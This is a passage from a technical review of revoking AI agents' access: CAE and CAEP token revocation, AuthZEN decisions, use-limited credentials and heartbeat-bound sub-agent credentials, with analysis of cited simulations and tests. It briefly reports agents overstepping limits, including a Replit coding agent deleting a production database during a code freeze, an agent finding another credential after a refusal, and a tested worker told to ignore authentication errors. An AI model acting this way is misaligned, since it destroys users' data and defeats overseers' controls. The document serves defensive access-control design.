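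Three measurements per event are too few for precise comparisons, but they agree with Microsoft's statement that critical events take minutes at most.

The finance-to-procurement transfer has the worst outcome, because removing a role is not one of the five events, and if the permission depends on a group, the change can take a day to take effect. Microsoft suggests revoking the user's sessions when a group change is urgent. ERNW measured that this takes about five minutes at Exchange. That is much faster, but it also forces the user to log in again for work the new role allows.

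ERNW also found that services sometimes accepted a request after they had started refusing requests, presumably because some servers had not yet received the update. People seldom retry fast enough to benefit from this, but an agent that repeats a refused call might well reach one of those servers.

#### Longer tokens

Microsoft lets tokens in CAE sessions last up to 28 hours, because events rather than expiry now end access. It says this makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". The security claim holds only if services rarely miss a revocation.

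Suppose a revocation event takes effect after five minutes, but a token stays usable until it expires if the service misses the event. If programs renew at expiry, a 28-hour token has an average of 14 hours left when access is revoked. If the service misses a share *p* of revocations, access continues for an average of 5(1 − *p*) + 840*p* minutes. With an ordinary one-hour token and no events, the average is 30 minutes. The long token has a shorter average than the one-hour token only if *p* is below about 3%, and a shorter average than a 90-minute token only if *p* is below about 5%. For changes that trigger no event, such as removing a role, *p* could be close to 100%.

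The longer lifetime is less common than Microsoft's documentation might suggest. ERNW found it for only 7 of the 33 Microsoft services that issued CAE tokens. A company can also return token lifetimes to 60–90 minutes, while keeping the events, by configuring how often users must sign in. That seems a sensible default for agents that can change anything important.

#### What it covers

Those 33 services were a small part of the 740 that ERNW could check. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure's main management interface, its key store or its storage service. Even where a service supports CAE, a program can still request an ordinary token, and ERNW found Microsoft's own applications doing so. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports CAE tokens for just three applications in 30 days of one small organisation's logs. Coverage is still growing,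 with Azure DevOps added in 2025 and Power Platform in August 2026.

Companies that build their own tools cannot receive CAE events on their servers, because Microsoft offers no public interface for this. A company's own MCP server, for example, would check the token's signature and keep accepting it after the account was disabled. Microsoft's network access product, Global Secure Access, partially protects such a server by applying CAE to the connection in front of it. ERNW considers it unclear what happens if someone uses the server's token outside that connection.

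For agents, coverage also depends on whose identity the token carries. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes three arrangements:

- **The agent acts on behalf of a user.** Entra ID issues the token to the user, so disabling the user's account should affect the agent wherever the service and the program both support CAE.
- **The agent uses its own identity.** The token has no link to the employee who started the work, so disabling that employee's account does not revoke it.
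- **The agent has its own user account.** An administrator sets it up like a colleague, with a mailbox and group memberships. Disabling a human colleague's account again leaves the agent's access alone.

Microsoft re-evaluates its access policies when any of these agents requests a token, but an agent that uses an API key bypasses them. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for software identities applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph and responds to only three events: disabling the identity, deleting it, or rating it high risk. It covers a company's own applications but not the managed identities that Azure provides, and the document does not mention agent identities. A company should therefore test whether disabling an agent's identity cuts off a token already in use.

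### Decisions at each request

A pushed event updates a service's records, but the service still has to check them when the agent makes a call. AuthZEN, another OpenID Foundation standard, covers that step. Its Authorization API became final in January 2026 (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). It defines how an application queries a separate decision service about whether to allow a request, based on the subject, action, resource and context. At 11:20, the finance system could check whether this user, through this agent, may change this supplier's bank details.

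Tulshibagwale and Gazitt (2025) explain in *How AuthZEN, and Shared Signals & CAEP complement each other* that loading one web page can require hundreds of access decisions, so the decision service has to answer from local data, which may be out of date. Fetching every fact from other cloud services for each decision would slow the application and make it fail whenever one of those services failed. CAEP can deliver changes in the background, so the local data is reasonably fresh when a decision is needed.

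The table shows what each combination does after the 11:00 transfer. It assumes that a server without a decision service can only accept a session or end it.

| | No pushed events | Pushed events |
|---|---|---|
| **Server checks only the token** | Bank details can change until the token is renewed at 11:45 | The session ends, including work that procurement staff may do |
| **Server asks a decision service each time** | Bank details can change until the local data is refreshed | The server refuses the change of bank details and allows the purchase order |

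The bottom right cell is what a company would want, but the connection between the two standards is unfinished. Tulshibagwale and Gazitt wrote that the AuthZEN group planned to build on Shared Signals in the second half of 2025 as it worked on changes to groups and resource ownership. Integration with Shared Signals was still on the group's list for 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit*.

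In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two newer draft profiles that deal with agents more directly. One lets MCP tools describe the authorization check each call needs, and the other handles requests that policy cannot allow yet. In the example for the second, an agent tries to make a payment above a threshold. The decision service replies that the payment needs approval, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. After a manager approves, the service evaluates the policy again before the payment goes ahead. LangChain's approval pause lacked this second evaluation in Santos-Grueiro's tests, although the evaluation too needs current data.

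In the same announcement, Okta executive Nick Davis argues that agents now work around policy limits in increasingly complex ways and need a proper way to handle "no". Okta has a commercial interest here because it sells identity software, but a reply that names the missing approval is more useful to an agent than a 401 error alone.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that one service without support can undo much of the benefit. An agent with ten tools may lose access to nine within seconds and keep the tenth until its token expires. Tulshibagwale replies that adoption is growing, and names Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and Omnissa among the companies involved. The Foundation's executive director, Gail Hodges, told Biometric Update that final status would allow many governments to adopt the standards. Both points are fair, but a list of adopters doesn't show which events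 each one sends or how it responds to those it receives. To find out, a company would have to run Piszczek's test on its own services with a revoked credential.

Lost events are harder to notice than missing support, because a stream that delivers no events may have failed, or nobody's access may have changed. The framework lets a receiver check the stream's status and request a test event. These checks should reveal a broken connection, but not an event that the transmitter failed to create or that the receiver couldn't match to a session. Short-lived tokens limit the damage in all of these cases, so lengthening them to 28 hours seems a poor tradeoff. A server with no network connection needs a different method, such as a credential that expires if a regular signal stops.

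Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. This is an argument against five-minute tokens, but it does little to justify a lifetime of more than a day.

The proponents have the better case on traffic. If 1,000 employees each have one relevant change a month and the identity provider pushes each change to 50 services, it sends about 1,700 messages a day. Looking up access for every request from a thousand agents would take 8.64 million lookups a day. Even if the 50 services polled once a minute instead of receiving pushed changes, they would make only 72,000 requests a day. Engineering is a larger expense than the messages, because every service needs code to manage streams, match users and apply the changes, and a small supplier may see little reason to pay for it.

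Revocation can also interrupt legitimate work, since an event that ends a session can leave a task half done, just as an expired token can. Mistakes are also slow to undo. If an administrator disables the wrong account in Microsoft's system and restores it a minute later, Exchange may not recognise the account for another 35 to 40 minutes. Under CAEP, a receiver can narrow access instead of ending it, using the information in a token claims change event. For role changes, the receiver depends on that event, but conforming products may leave it out and Microsoft does not list it among its critical events.

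## Credentials limited by number of uses

If a service misses a revocation notice, it keeps accepting the agent's token until the token expires, and a fast agent can do a lot before then. An issuer can instead make a credential that stops working after a fixed number of uses, however quickly the agent uses it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, proposed use-limited credentials for AI agents. The basic idea is probably older, since Santos-Grueiro cites research on "consumable credentials" in access control.

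### What the OpenID Foundation's paper proposed

South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem. Ordinary access tokens are already hard to cancel, and some newer formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a more restricted copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. If the user then withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to cancel the copies further down the chain.

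South's main remedies rely on messages between services. They include the Shared Signals Framework and OpenID Provider Commands, a protocol that lets an identity provider order a service to end a particular account's session. South also separates revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity, because a revoked agent may still be registered with other services that trust it.

A use limit is a backstop for revocations that arrive late. South considers expiry times poorly suited to fast agents and suggests allowing each agent a strictly limited number of operations, so the maximum damage is known. South covers this in one short paragraph, without suggesting a number, specifying who counts the uses, or explaining what happens when they run out.

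Speed matters because one instruction can lead to many actions. In South's example, an analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and move funds. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that rate limits and anomaly detection tuned for people may react too slowly to agents.

### A token as a cached copy

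In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) used the theory of processor design to work out what a use limit guarantees. Each core of a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster to read than main memory. When one core changes a piece of data, the copies in other caches become out of date. Chip designers use rules called coherence protocols to control when a core may rely on its copy.

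An access token is also a copy, in this case of a permission that existed when the issuer created the token. A revocation changes the original, and any agent with a token is then working from an outdated copy. Chip designers' methods for dealing with such copies have counterparts in access control:

- The processor can invalidate every copy as soon as the original changes, much as an identity provider pushes out a revocation notice.
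- Each copy can have a lease and become invalid when the lease runs out, like an expiring token. Some graphics processors use this method.
- A core can use its copies freely between agreed synchronisation points, where it fetches fresh data. With a use-limited credential, the agent reaches such a point after every *n* uses.

Parakhin takes the comparison further with MESI, a standard protocol that marks each copy with one of four states. Modified corresponds to an agent that has delegated its permission, Exclusive to the only holder of a credential, Shared to one of several holders, and Invalid to an agent whose permission is revoked. Parakhin adds intermediate states for revocations that have been sent but not yet confirmed, which is when unauthorized actions happen.

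The analogy is inexact. A Modified copy in a processor is newer than the one in main memory, whereas an agent never has a newer version of its permission than the issuer does. Parakhin also notes that processors enforce these rules through their physical connections, while access control depends on software following a protocol. The analogy helps lay out the options, but the limits below do not depend on it.

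### Four limits on unauthorized actions

The table shows the most actions an agent can take after the issuer revokes its permission, assuming the agent takes *v* actions per tick. A tick is the unit of time in Parakhin's simulation.

| Method | Maximum unauthorized actions |
|---|---|
| Pushed notice | *v* × network delay |
| Periodic check | *v* × (network delay + time between checks) |
| Expiring token | *v* × token lifetime |
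| Credential good for *n* uses | *n* |

The first three limits all multiply speed by time. With a 60-second token, someone making one request a second could make 60 unauthorized requests, while software making 10,000 a second could make 600,000. The proof of the fourth limit is short:

1. The issuer grants a credential good for *n* uses, and the agent has used it *k* times when the revocation comes.
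2. The agent can use it *n* − *k* more times.
3. It then has to request a new credential, and the issuer refuses because it has recorded the revocation.
4. The agent therefore takes at most *n* − *k* unauthorized actions, which is never more than *n*.

The agent's speed affects only how soon it runs out of uses. Step 3 fails if the issuer copies the user's role from the original approval, because the agent then gets another *n* uses each time it runs out.

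The proof limits the number of actions but not the period over which they can happen. With a fresh 50-use credential at 11:00, the agent in the finance-to-procurement timeline would have got 50 requests through instead of 270, and would have run out in a little over eight minutes. But an agent that sends one request an hour could keep using a withdrawn permission for two days.

Adding an expiry time solves this. If a credential has both limits, the maximum number of actions is the smaller of *n* and the agent's speed times the credential's lifetime. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that combines the two limits. In its example banking policy, a token for sending money allows one call and lasts 30 seconds. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten actions a second should not hold time-limited credentials, but the problem is limiting them only by time.

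### What the simulation found

Parakhin simulated each method ten times in three scenarios. The table gives the average number of unauthorized actions.

| Method | Sales agent | Banking | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic check | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiring token | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Use limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

#### The sales agent

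In the sales scenario, one agent updates customer records at 100 actions per tick, and the revocation comes at the start. A token that expires after 60 ticks allows 6,000 unauthorized actions, 120 times as many as a credential limited to 50 uses. Every run gave the same result because the agent's speed never changed. The simulation therefore confirms that the software follows the formulas, but adds little evidence about real systems.

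Parakhin's formula gives 2,400 for periodic checks using a network delay of one tick, but the scenario lists a delay of five, which would give 2,800. This match is therefore less exact than it appears, though the ranking would stay the same.

#### Banking

The banking scenario has ten agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. At tick 100, the issuer has to revoke a chain of three delegations. Pushed notices do best, followed by expiring tokens and then the use limit.

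The chosen settings explain this. Tokens last 120 ticks, and an agent that acts in half of all ticks takes about 120 ticks to use up a credential's 60 uses, so the two limits are almost the same. At the time of the revocation, each token had 20 ticks left and each credential had about 10 uses left. Across three agents, either limit allows about 30 more actions, close to the reported 29.9 and 32.3.

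The same calculation predicts how much a use limit will help in other cases. Multiplying the agent's speed by the token's lifetime and dividing by *n* gives 120 for the sales agent and 1 for banking. A company could work this out from its own logs without running a simulation.

The banking scenario also shows that a use limit can leave a slow agent with access for longer. The longest delay before an agent lost its permission averaged 37 ticks with the use limit, compared with 10 for pushed notices, 20 for expiring tokens and 23 for periodic checks.

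#### The sudden burst

In the remaining scenario, an agent speeds up to 12 actions per tick at tick 50. Software that scores each agent's behaviour detects the change and revokes its permissions. Parakhin reports that the use limit allowed 184 times fewer unauthorized actions than the expiring token. But the tokens last 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no token could expire, and the ratio depends mostly on when Parakhin stopped the simulation. A ten-tick token would have allowed at most 120 actions at that speed.

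Periodic checks did better than the use limit here, with 10.8 unauthorized actions against 16.0. Timing helped both methods. The agent checked every ten ticks, but the revocation went unnoticed for only about two. The use limit was 100, so the agent had probably spent most of its uses before the revocation. If it had renewed its credential just before the revocation, it could have taken up to 100 unauthorized actions. Parakhin accepts that no single ranking of the methods holds across the three scenarios.

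#### Checking every request

Parakhin calls the periodic method "check-on-use", but the sales agent checks only every 23 ticks, or once in 2,300 actions. Looking up the token on every request would beat all four results in the sales scenario.

A credential good for one use would have nearly the same effect, because the agent would have to contact the issuer before every action. Raising the number of uses, *n*, reduces that traffic but lets more unauthorized actions through.

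### What renewals cost

Parakhin calculates the overhead by dividing the time for one renewal, assumed to be one tick, by *n*. This gives 2% at *n* = 50 and 10% at *n* = 10. These figures are calculated, not measured, and describe the share of actions that need a renewal.

The added traffic is manageable. A thousand agents that each send a request every ten seconds would make 172,800 renewals a day at *n* = 50, or 864,000 at *n* = 10. The higher figure is a little over twice the number of renewals with five-minute tokens, but a tenth of the traffic from looking up every request.

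Waiting for renewals slows a faster agent proportionally more. Suppose a renewal takes a tenth of a second and *n* is 50. An agent that makes ten requests a second works for five seconds between renewals, so waiting adds 2% to its running time. At 100 requests a second, it works for half a second between renewals, and waiting adds 20%. Parakhin's sales agent would use 50 actions in half a tick and then wait a whole tick, spending two-thirds of its time waiting.

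The program could avoid this by requesting the next credential before the current one runs out. But if permission were revoked just after the new one was issued, the agent would have more than *n* uses left, because it would hold a full new credential plus whatever remained on the old one.

A small limit also makes the agent depend on the issuer, even more than a short-lived token does. If the issuer goes down, an agent making 100 requests a second with a 50-use credential stops within half a second.

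### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent keeps its own counter and requests a renewal when the counter reaches zero. A real system can't rely on this, because a compromised agent could ignore its counter. Something outside the agent has to count the uses and refuse any beyond the limit.

Use limits are difficult to enforce with self-contained tokens, because a service that checks only the signature has no record of how often the agent has used the token elsewhere. If ten services each keep a separate count, a 50-use token could work 500 times. The services could share a counter, but then they would have to contact a central record on every request, which self-contained tokens normally make unnecessary.

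A shared record could also store revocations. AgentCap does this with a gateway that checks whether someone has revoked the token and whether it has any calls left. Once the gateway has the revocation, it can stop the agent without the count. The count is still useful when the revocation is late, and it limits what a hijacked agent can do with a permission that is still valid.

Even if the counter is accurate, the limit applies to each credential separately. An agent with ten tools and a 50-use credential for each could take 500 unauthorized actions. If it also started 20 sub-agents, each with its own equivalent set of credentials, they could take another 10,000. Parakhin acknowledges that the total across a chain of agents can exceed the limit for one credential.

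#### A new token for the same job

A well-behaved agent can also get around a use limit by accident. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The agent uses a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent assumes the transfer failed and asks for another token. An issuer that tracks only used tokens grants it, and the user pays twice.

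To find out how often agents repeat requests like this, Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 10,152 runs, the agents made an equivalent second request 39.8% of the time. The rate depended on what had gone wrong:

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with an equivalent request |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
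| Delegation or restart | 24% |

A system that only tracked used tokens rejected the old token every time, but it also issued a new one for every repeated request. The researchers' solution, CapLease, counts uses of the user's approval instead:

1. A permanent ledger creates one record for each approved action and confirmation, with the number of times the action may happen. A repeated request returns the same record.
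2. Before the agent acts, the ledger reserves one use. If two copies of the agent try to take the same use, only one succeeds.
3. The agent sends the request with a fixed key. If it has to retry, it sends the same key, so the receiving service can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result.
4. The ledger marks the use as spent once it has the service's receipt.

A sub-agent draws on its parent's remaining uses instead of getting its own. Revocations go through the same ledger, so one that arrives before step 2 stops the action. If it arrives later, the action may still go ahead.

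CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, as did a version that kept all the details on a server and sent the agent only a reference. The protection therefore comes from the permanent record rather than the token's design. If the receiving service doesn't recognise the repeated key, a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second payment. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

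CapLease's limit is the total number of uses the user approved, and getting more requires a new confirmation. Under Parakhin's scheme, by contrast, an agent whose permission is still valid gets another *n* uses whenever it runs out, so the limit restricts only how long a revocation can go unnoticed.

### When a few actions are enough

A limit of 50 uses counts every action equally, however serious it is. Parakhin notes that an attacker in control of an agent could choose the 50 most damaging actions. Even an honest agent could do serious harm with a few actions. At 11:20 in the timeline, a single change to a supplier's bank details could send a large payment to the wrong account. A use limit also does not affect the payroll data already in the agent's context.

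The number of times a credential can be used should depend on how much harm each use could do. A company might allow hundreds of calendar lookups per credential but only one payment. AgentCap lets developers set a separate limit for each kind of action. Its banking policy also requires the recipient of a payment to come from a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, and not only from a document the agent has read.

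With GPT-5.4, AgentCap blocked every attack in two collections of tests that hide malicious instructions in the agent's data. These tests don't cover a change in the user's role, and AgentCap could easily miss one. Before it issues a token, it checks seven conditions, including the agent's trust score, the stated purpose and the source of sensitive details, but not the user's current role. After the 11:00 transfer, AgentCap could keep issuing new single-use tokens for finance payments until someone changed its policy or revoked the agent's access.

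The trust score probably wouldn't help either, because an agent that carries on with yesterday's ordinary finance work gives the system little reason to lower it. An agent's score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each suspicious event, to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second event and all access after the third.

### The Replit database deletion

Parakhin illustrates the damage that revoked but unexpired credentials can cause with a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, and the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

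Fortune's account doesn't mention a revoked credential. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?*, a post from Parakhin's employer, attributes the deletion to "standing credentials", meaning access that was still in force. Okta also says the agent ran thousands of commands a minute, which Fortune doesn't report.

Lemkin's freeze in effect revoked the agent's permission to change anything, but there is no sign that anyone withdrew its database access. An issuer with no record of the freeze would have renewed a use-limited credential as usual. Even without renewal, one remaining use could have been enough, because deleting a database can take a single command. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working in development would have no access to production data.

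## Credentials that need a regular signal from the parent agent

Stopping an agent does not cancel its sub-agents' credentials, even if those credentials have an expiry time or a use limit. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a credential that stops working within about 40 seconds after the parent agent stops, even if the services that check the credential have lost contact with its issuer.

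In Deochake's scenario, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's production software. Each can change code, trigger builds and deploy the result. Midway through, the parent begins producing patches with security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents' access tokens last an hour, so they can keep deploying flawed code until the tokens expire. Deochake calls such sub-agents "zombies".

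*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same failure. It recommends recursive shutdown, in which a parent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same, and a limit on how long any agent may run. But no signal will arrive if the parent has crashed or the sub-agent has lost its connection. The operator may also be wrong that the parent has stopped. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that a process can keep running after it is reported as stopped.

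### How the protocol works

The design relies on digital signatures. A private key produces a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The parent uses one key pair for its identity and another only for heartbeats, the short signed messages that show it is still running.

1. **Setup.** The parent derives the child's private key from a secret of its own and the child's ID. The child also gets a credential containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's ID. This ties the child to one parent.
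2. **Heartbeat.** The protocol divides time into numbered intervals, for example of ten seconds. In each interval, the parent signs a message based on the interval's number and sends it to its children. The message takes up 168 bytes and is the same for every child.
3. **Request.** When the child calls a service, the service replies with a random number. The child signs this number together with a recent heartbeat and returns the result with its credential.
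4. **Verification.** The service makes four checks, using the parent's public key, which it has already stored, and its own clock.

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The heartbeat is recent enough | Access after the parent has stopped |
| The parent signed the heartbeat | A forged heartbeat |
| The hash in the credential matches this parent and child | A heartbeat borrowed from another parent |
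| The child signed this random number | Use of a stolen credential without its key, or of a recorded request |

A child agent loses access once its last heartbeat from the parent gets too old, and only a holder of the parent's key can make a newer one. The service therefore doesn't need to be notified that the parent has stopped, whereas with CAEP, a lost notice leaves the child's access in place.

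*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) also revokes sub-agents without messaging them, but uses a central ledger. Once the ledger records that a parent has lost its authority, each descendant's next protected action fails. This is quicker than waiting for a heartbeat to expire, but every action has to go through the ledger. Deochake's service can decide whether to allow a request while disconnected if it stored the parent's public key beforehand. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

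If the agent at the top of a hierarchy stops, a coordinator below it could still be signing heartbeats for its own children. Deochake's verification algorithm covers only one parent, so for deeper hierarchies the service has to check signatures for each level.

### How long access can continue

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat every *D* seconds, the service accepts heartbeats up to *W* seconds old, and their clocks differ by at most *e* seconds. Deochake recommends *D* = 10, and the tests at that setting use *W* = 30. The service measures age in whole intervals, so it accepts a heartbeat from the current interval or any of the three before it.

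A heartbeat signed at 15:00:00 therefore works until 15:00:40. If the operator stops the parent at 15:00:01, just after it has signed, the child keeps its access for 39 seconds. If the operator stops it at 15:00:09, just before the next heartbeat, the child has 31 seconds left. With accurate clocks, the worst case is *W* + *D*, or 40 seconds, and the average for a random moment is 35. A service whose clock is slow will accept the heartbeat for longer, so the general bound is:

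revocation window ≤ *W* + *D* + *e*

A one-second clock error raises the worst case to 41 seconds, and a 30-second error raises it to 70. A fast clock shortens the window but can make the service refuse legitimate agents. Ordinary network time synchronisation keeps the error below a tenth of a second, so clock error should rarely matter unless a machine has been offline for a long time.

The reported 90-fold improvement comes from dividing 3,600 seconds, the lifetime of a one-hour token, by 40 seconds, the worst case for the credential that needs a regular signal. That is a fair comparison of worst cases, but the result depends on the chosen token. The averages are 30 minutes for the one-hour token and 35 seconds for the signal-dependent credential, which differ by a factor of about 51. Compared with a credential that expires after five minutes, which Deochake also includes, the worst case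 improves by a factor of only 7.5.

The baseline also assumes that the service checks tokens locally. If the service checked every token with the issuer instead, it would usually cut off a revoked token sooner than heartbeats do. Deochake objects that this method "fails open" when the issuer is unreachable, but a service could instead refuse requests until the connection returns. The more convincing advantage of heartbeats is that legitimate work can continue during such an outage, as long as the parent can still reach its children.

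Fifty sub-agents, each taking 100 actions a second, could still take 200,000 actions in 40 seconds. A use limit on each credential would cap the total, so the two methods would work well together.

### Tests with and without a model

In tests of the protocol alone, access after revocation lasted at most 39.2 seconds at the recommended setting, where the bound is 40 seconds, and at most 7.8 seconds with a two-second interval, where the bound is 8. Deochake also cut a child off from the network after one heartbeat. The service accepted the child's requests for the next three intervals and refused them in the fourth, which is consistent with the bound.

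In other tests, agents running on GPT-4o-mini edited files, reviewed code, queried databases and ran shell commands in a sandbox. These tests used a shorter bound of 20 seconds.

In one test, Deochake killed the parent agent of five workers that were calling tools continuously. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test measured. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The rate was about four calls a second both times, so the heartbeats affected only how long the calls continued. At that rate, the recommended 40-second bound would allow about 160 calls, and a full hour about 14,000. Deochake's chart of this test shows zero calls with heartbeats because it counts only calls made after the window closes, so it is fairer to compare the 48 calls made before then with the 175.

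The largest test with models had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the top agent, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. Agents at the bottom lost it no later than those near the top.

A worker also received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. With only guardrails (software that filters an agent's inputs and outputs) in place, it made 20 successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it still tried to continue, but all ten attempts failed once its heartbeat had expired.

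Five ordinary tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with heartbeats and 19,561 without, an overhead of 0.71%. A single model response took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, so normal variation could easily hide or produce a 139-millisecond difference. The overhead per tool call, about 6.5 milliseconds, is more informative. It fell to 0.26 milliseconds in a version written in Rust, and the time to verify a request stayed much the same from 10 to 10,000 agents.

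GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Its age hardly affects the main result, because a service that checks signatures treats a request the same way whichever model sent it. But a faster agent would fit more calls into the window, and the overhead would be a larger share of its running time. A more capable agent might also respond to a refusal by looking for another credential, as the coding agent that deleted Railway's storage volume did. Deochake's tests do not measure how often that happens.

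### When heartbeats get lost

A sub-agent that stops receiving heartbeats loses access even if its parent is running normally. At the recommended setting, a 40-second delivery failure freezes every sub-agent. Deochake considers this the right default for safety but unacceptable for critical work.

Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals to see how often lost messages cause wrongful refusals. A child that has been running for a while loses access only if it misses four heartbeats in a row. If each message is lost with probability *p*, the expected share of requests wrongly refused is *p*⁴, but the simulated rates were higher.

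| Messages lost | Wrongful refusals in the simulation | Four misses in a row | Misses at the start included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | Under 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.0006% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 0.81% | 1.20% |

Deochake attributes the low rates of wrongful refusal to the four-miss rule, but at 10% loss that rule accounts for only a small part of the refusals. Most of the rest probably come from children that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. The last column adds these refusals, assuming each child makes one request per interval, and its figures are close to the simulation's. If this explanation is right, a parent could avoid most wrongful refusals at ordinary loss rates by including a heartbeat with each new credential.

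The simulation treats each lost message as independent, but a real network fault often affects every child at once and lasts for minutes. Tolerating a few missed messages would not help then. Deochake also tested a network in which agents forward heartbeats to randomly chosen peers. With three peers each, about 11% of agents had no route to the parent and could never authenticate. With five, none had this problem, even when 10% of messages were lost.

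#### The price of fewer refusals

Deochake suggests three ways to reduce wrongful refusals. Two of them lengthen the revocation window.

| Measure | Wrongful refusals at 10% loss | Worst-case window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 40 seconds |
| Send each heartbeat by two independent routes | 0.01% | 40 seconds |
| Sign three heartbeats in advance | 0.01% | 70 seconds |
| Accept heartbeats for one extra interval | Not tested | 50 seconds |

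Heartbeats signed in advance remain valid after the parent stops. If the children already hold the next three, their credentials work for 30 seconds longer than they otherwise would, which reduces the 90-fold improvement to about 51-fold. If a parent signed an hour of heartbeats for a planned disconnection, the credentials could keep working for over an hour after it stopped. Deochake advises limiting the supply to a small multiple of the freshness window. Replacing the parent's heartbeat key would cancel the supply sooner, but only at services that can receive the new key, so the operator would again need a network connection.

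Services also have to reject heartbeats dated in the future. The published algorithm checks only that a heartbeat isn't too old, although Deochake's tests did reject future ones. When the network allows, a parent can ask its children to shut down cleanly by broadcasting a special heartbeat numbered 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a developer copied the algorithm literally, a child that kept this heartbeat could present it as fresh practically forever.

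### What a running parent doesn't prove

When the user moves from finance to procurement at 11:00 in the timeline, the parent agent keeps running and signing heartbeats. Its sub-agents therefore keep their finance access until someone stops the parent or issues new credentials to it and its sub-agents.

Deochake suggests letting the underlying tokens last for 24 hours, since heartbeats now end access, but this makes the case worse. A sub-agent's token issued at 09:00 would then carry the finance role until 09:00 the next day, whereas the one-hour token in the timeline lost it at 11:45. Services that don't support heartbeats would probably ignore the extra fields and accept the token as an ordinary one for the whole day. It seems safer to keep the short lifetime and add heartbeats.

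Reid and colleagues argue that a permission change during a task must interrupt the agents in a delegation chain, because a check at the start isn't enough. Heartbeats could help if a service outside the agent held the signing key and checked with the identity provider before signing each one. One lookup every ten seconds would cover the parent and all its sub-agents, however many requests they made. A role change would then take effect within about 40 seconds of reaching the organisation's record. This extends Deochake's design, but it is blunt because withholding the heartbeat would also stop work that procurement staff are allowed to do.

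A heartbeat doesn't show that the parent is working properly either. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for monitoring agents, warns that a separate part of the program can keep sending heartbeats while the agent's main work is stuck. It recommends sending them from the main loop, with a counter that rises as work progresses, but acknowledges that a compromised agent can fake both the heartbeats and the counter. Its monitoring server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 missed intervals, or 25 seconds at a ten-second interval. This limit can be shorter than Deochake's 40 seconds because a mistake produces only a false alarm.

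#### Revoking one child

A parent can, in principle, revoke one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But every child receives the same heartbeat, and nothing in it identifies the recipient, so an excluded child could get a copy from a sibling and pass all four checks. If agents forward heartbeats to their peers, it might receive one without asking. Signing a separate heartbeat for each child would prevent this. At the measured speed of the Rust version, that would take about 50 milliseconds per interval for 1,000 children.

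This weakness matters if someone steals a child's key. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real child could both authenticate while the parent was running, and both lost access 13.2 seconds after it stopped. An operator who wanted to keep the other children working would have to exclude the stolen identity instead.

A child agent can also lose access when it still has permission from a second source. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking delegations between agents, requires an agent to stay active if another valid chain authorizes it, as in ResidualAuth's opening example. Deochake ties each credential to one parent, so such an agent would need a second credential to continue.

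#### If someone steals the parent's key

Someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing with it after the operator has shut the parent down. Services then need an instruction to stop trusting the key, which they can't receive while offline. Deochake proposes keeping the key in a secure enclave, protected hardware that signs messages without releasing the key. This prevents copying, but an attacker who controls the parent's software might still be able to request signatures until the operator shuts off the hardware too.

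Deochake also excludes the time needed to notice a problem. If the coding assistant produces flawed patches for 20 minutes before anyone stops it, the sub-agents can deploy them for up to 20 minutes and 40 seconds, and jobs that other services have already accepted can continue after that.

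## Permission that ends with the task instead of the session

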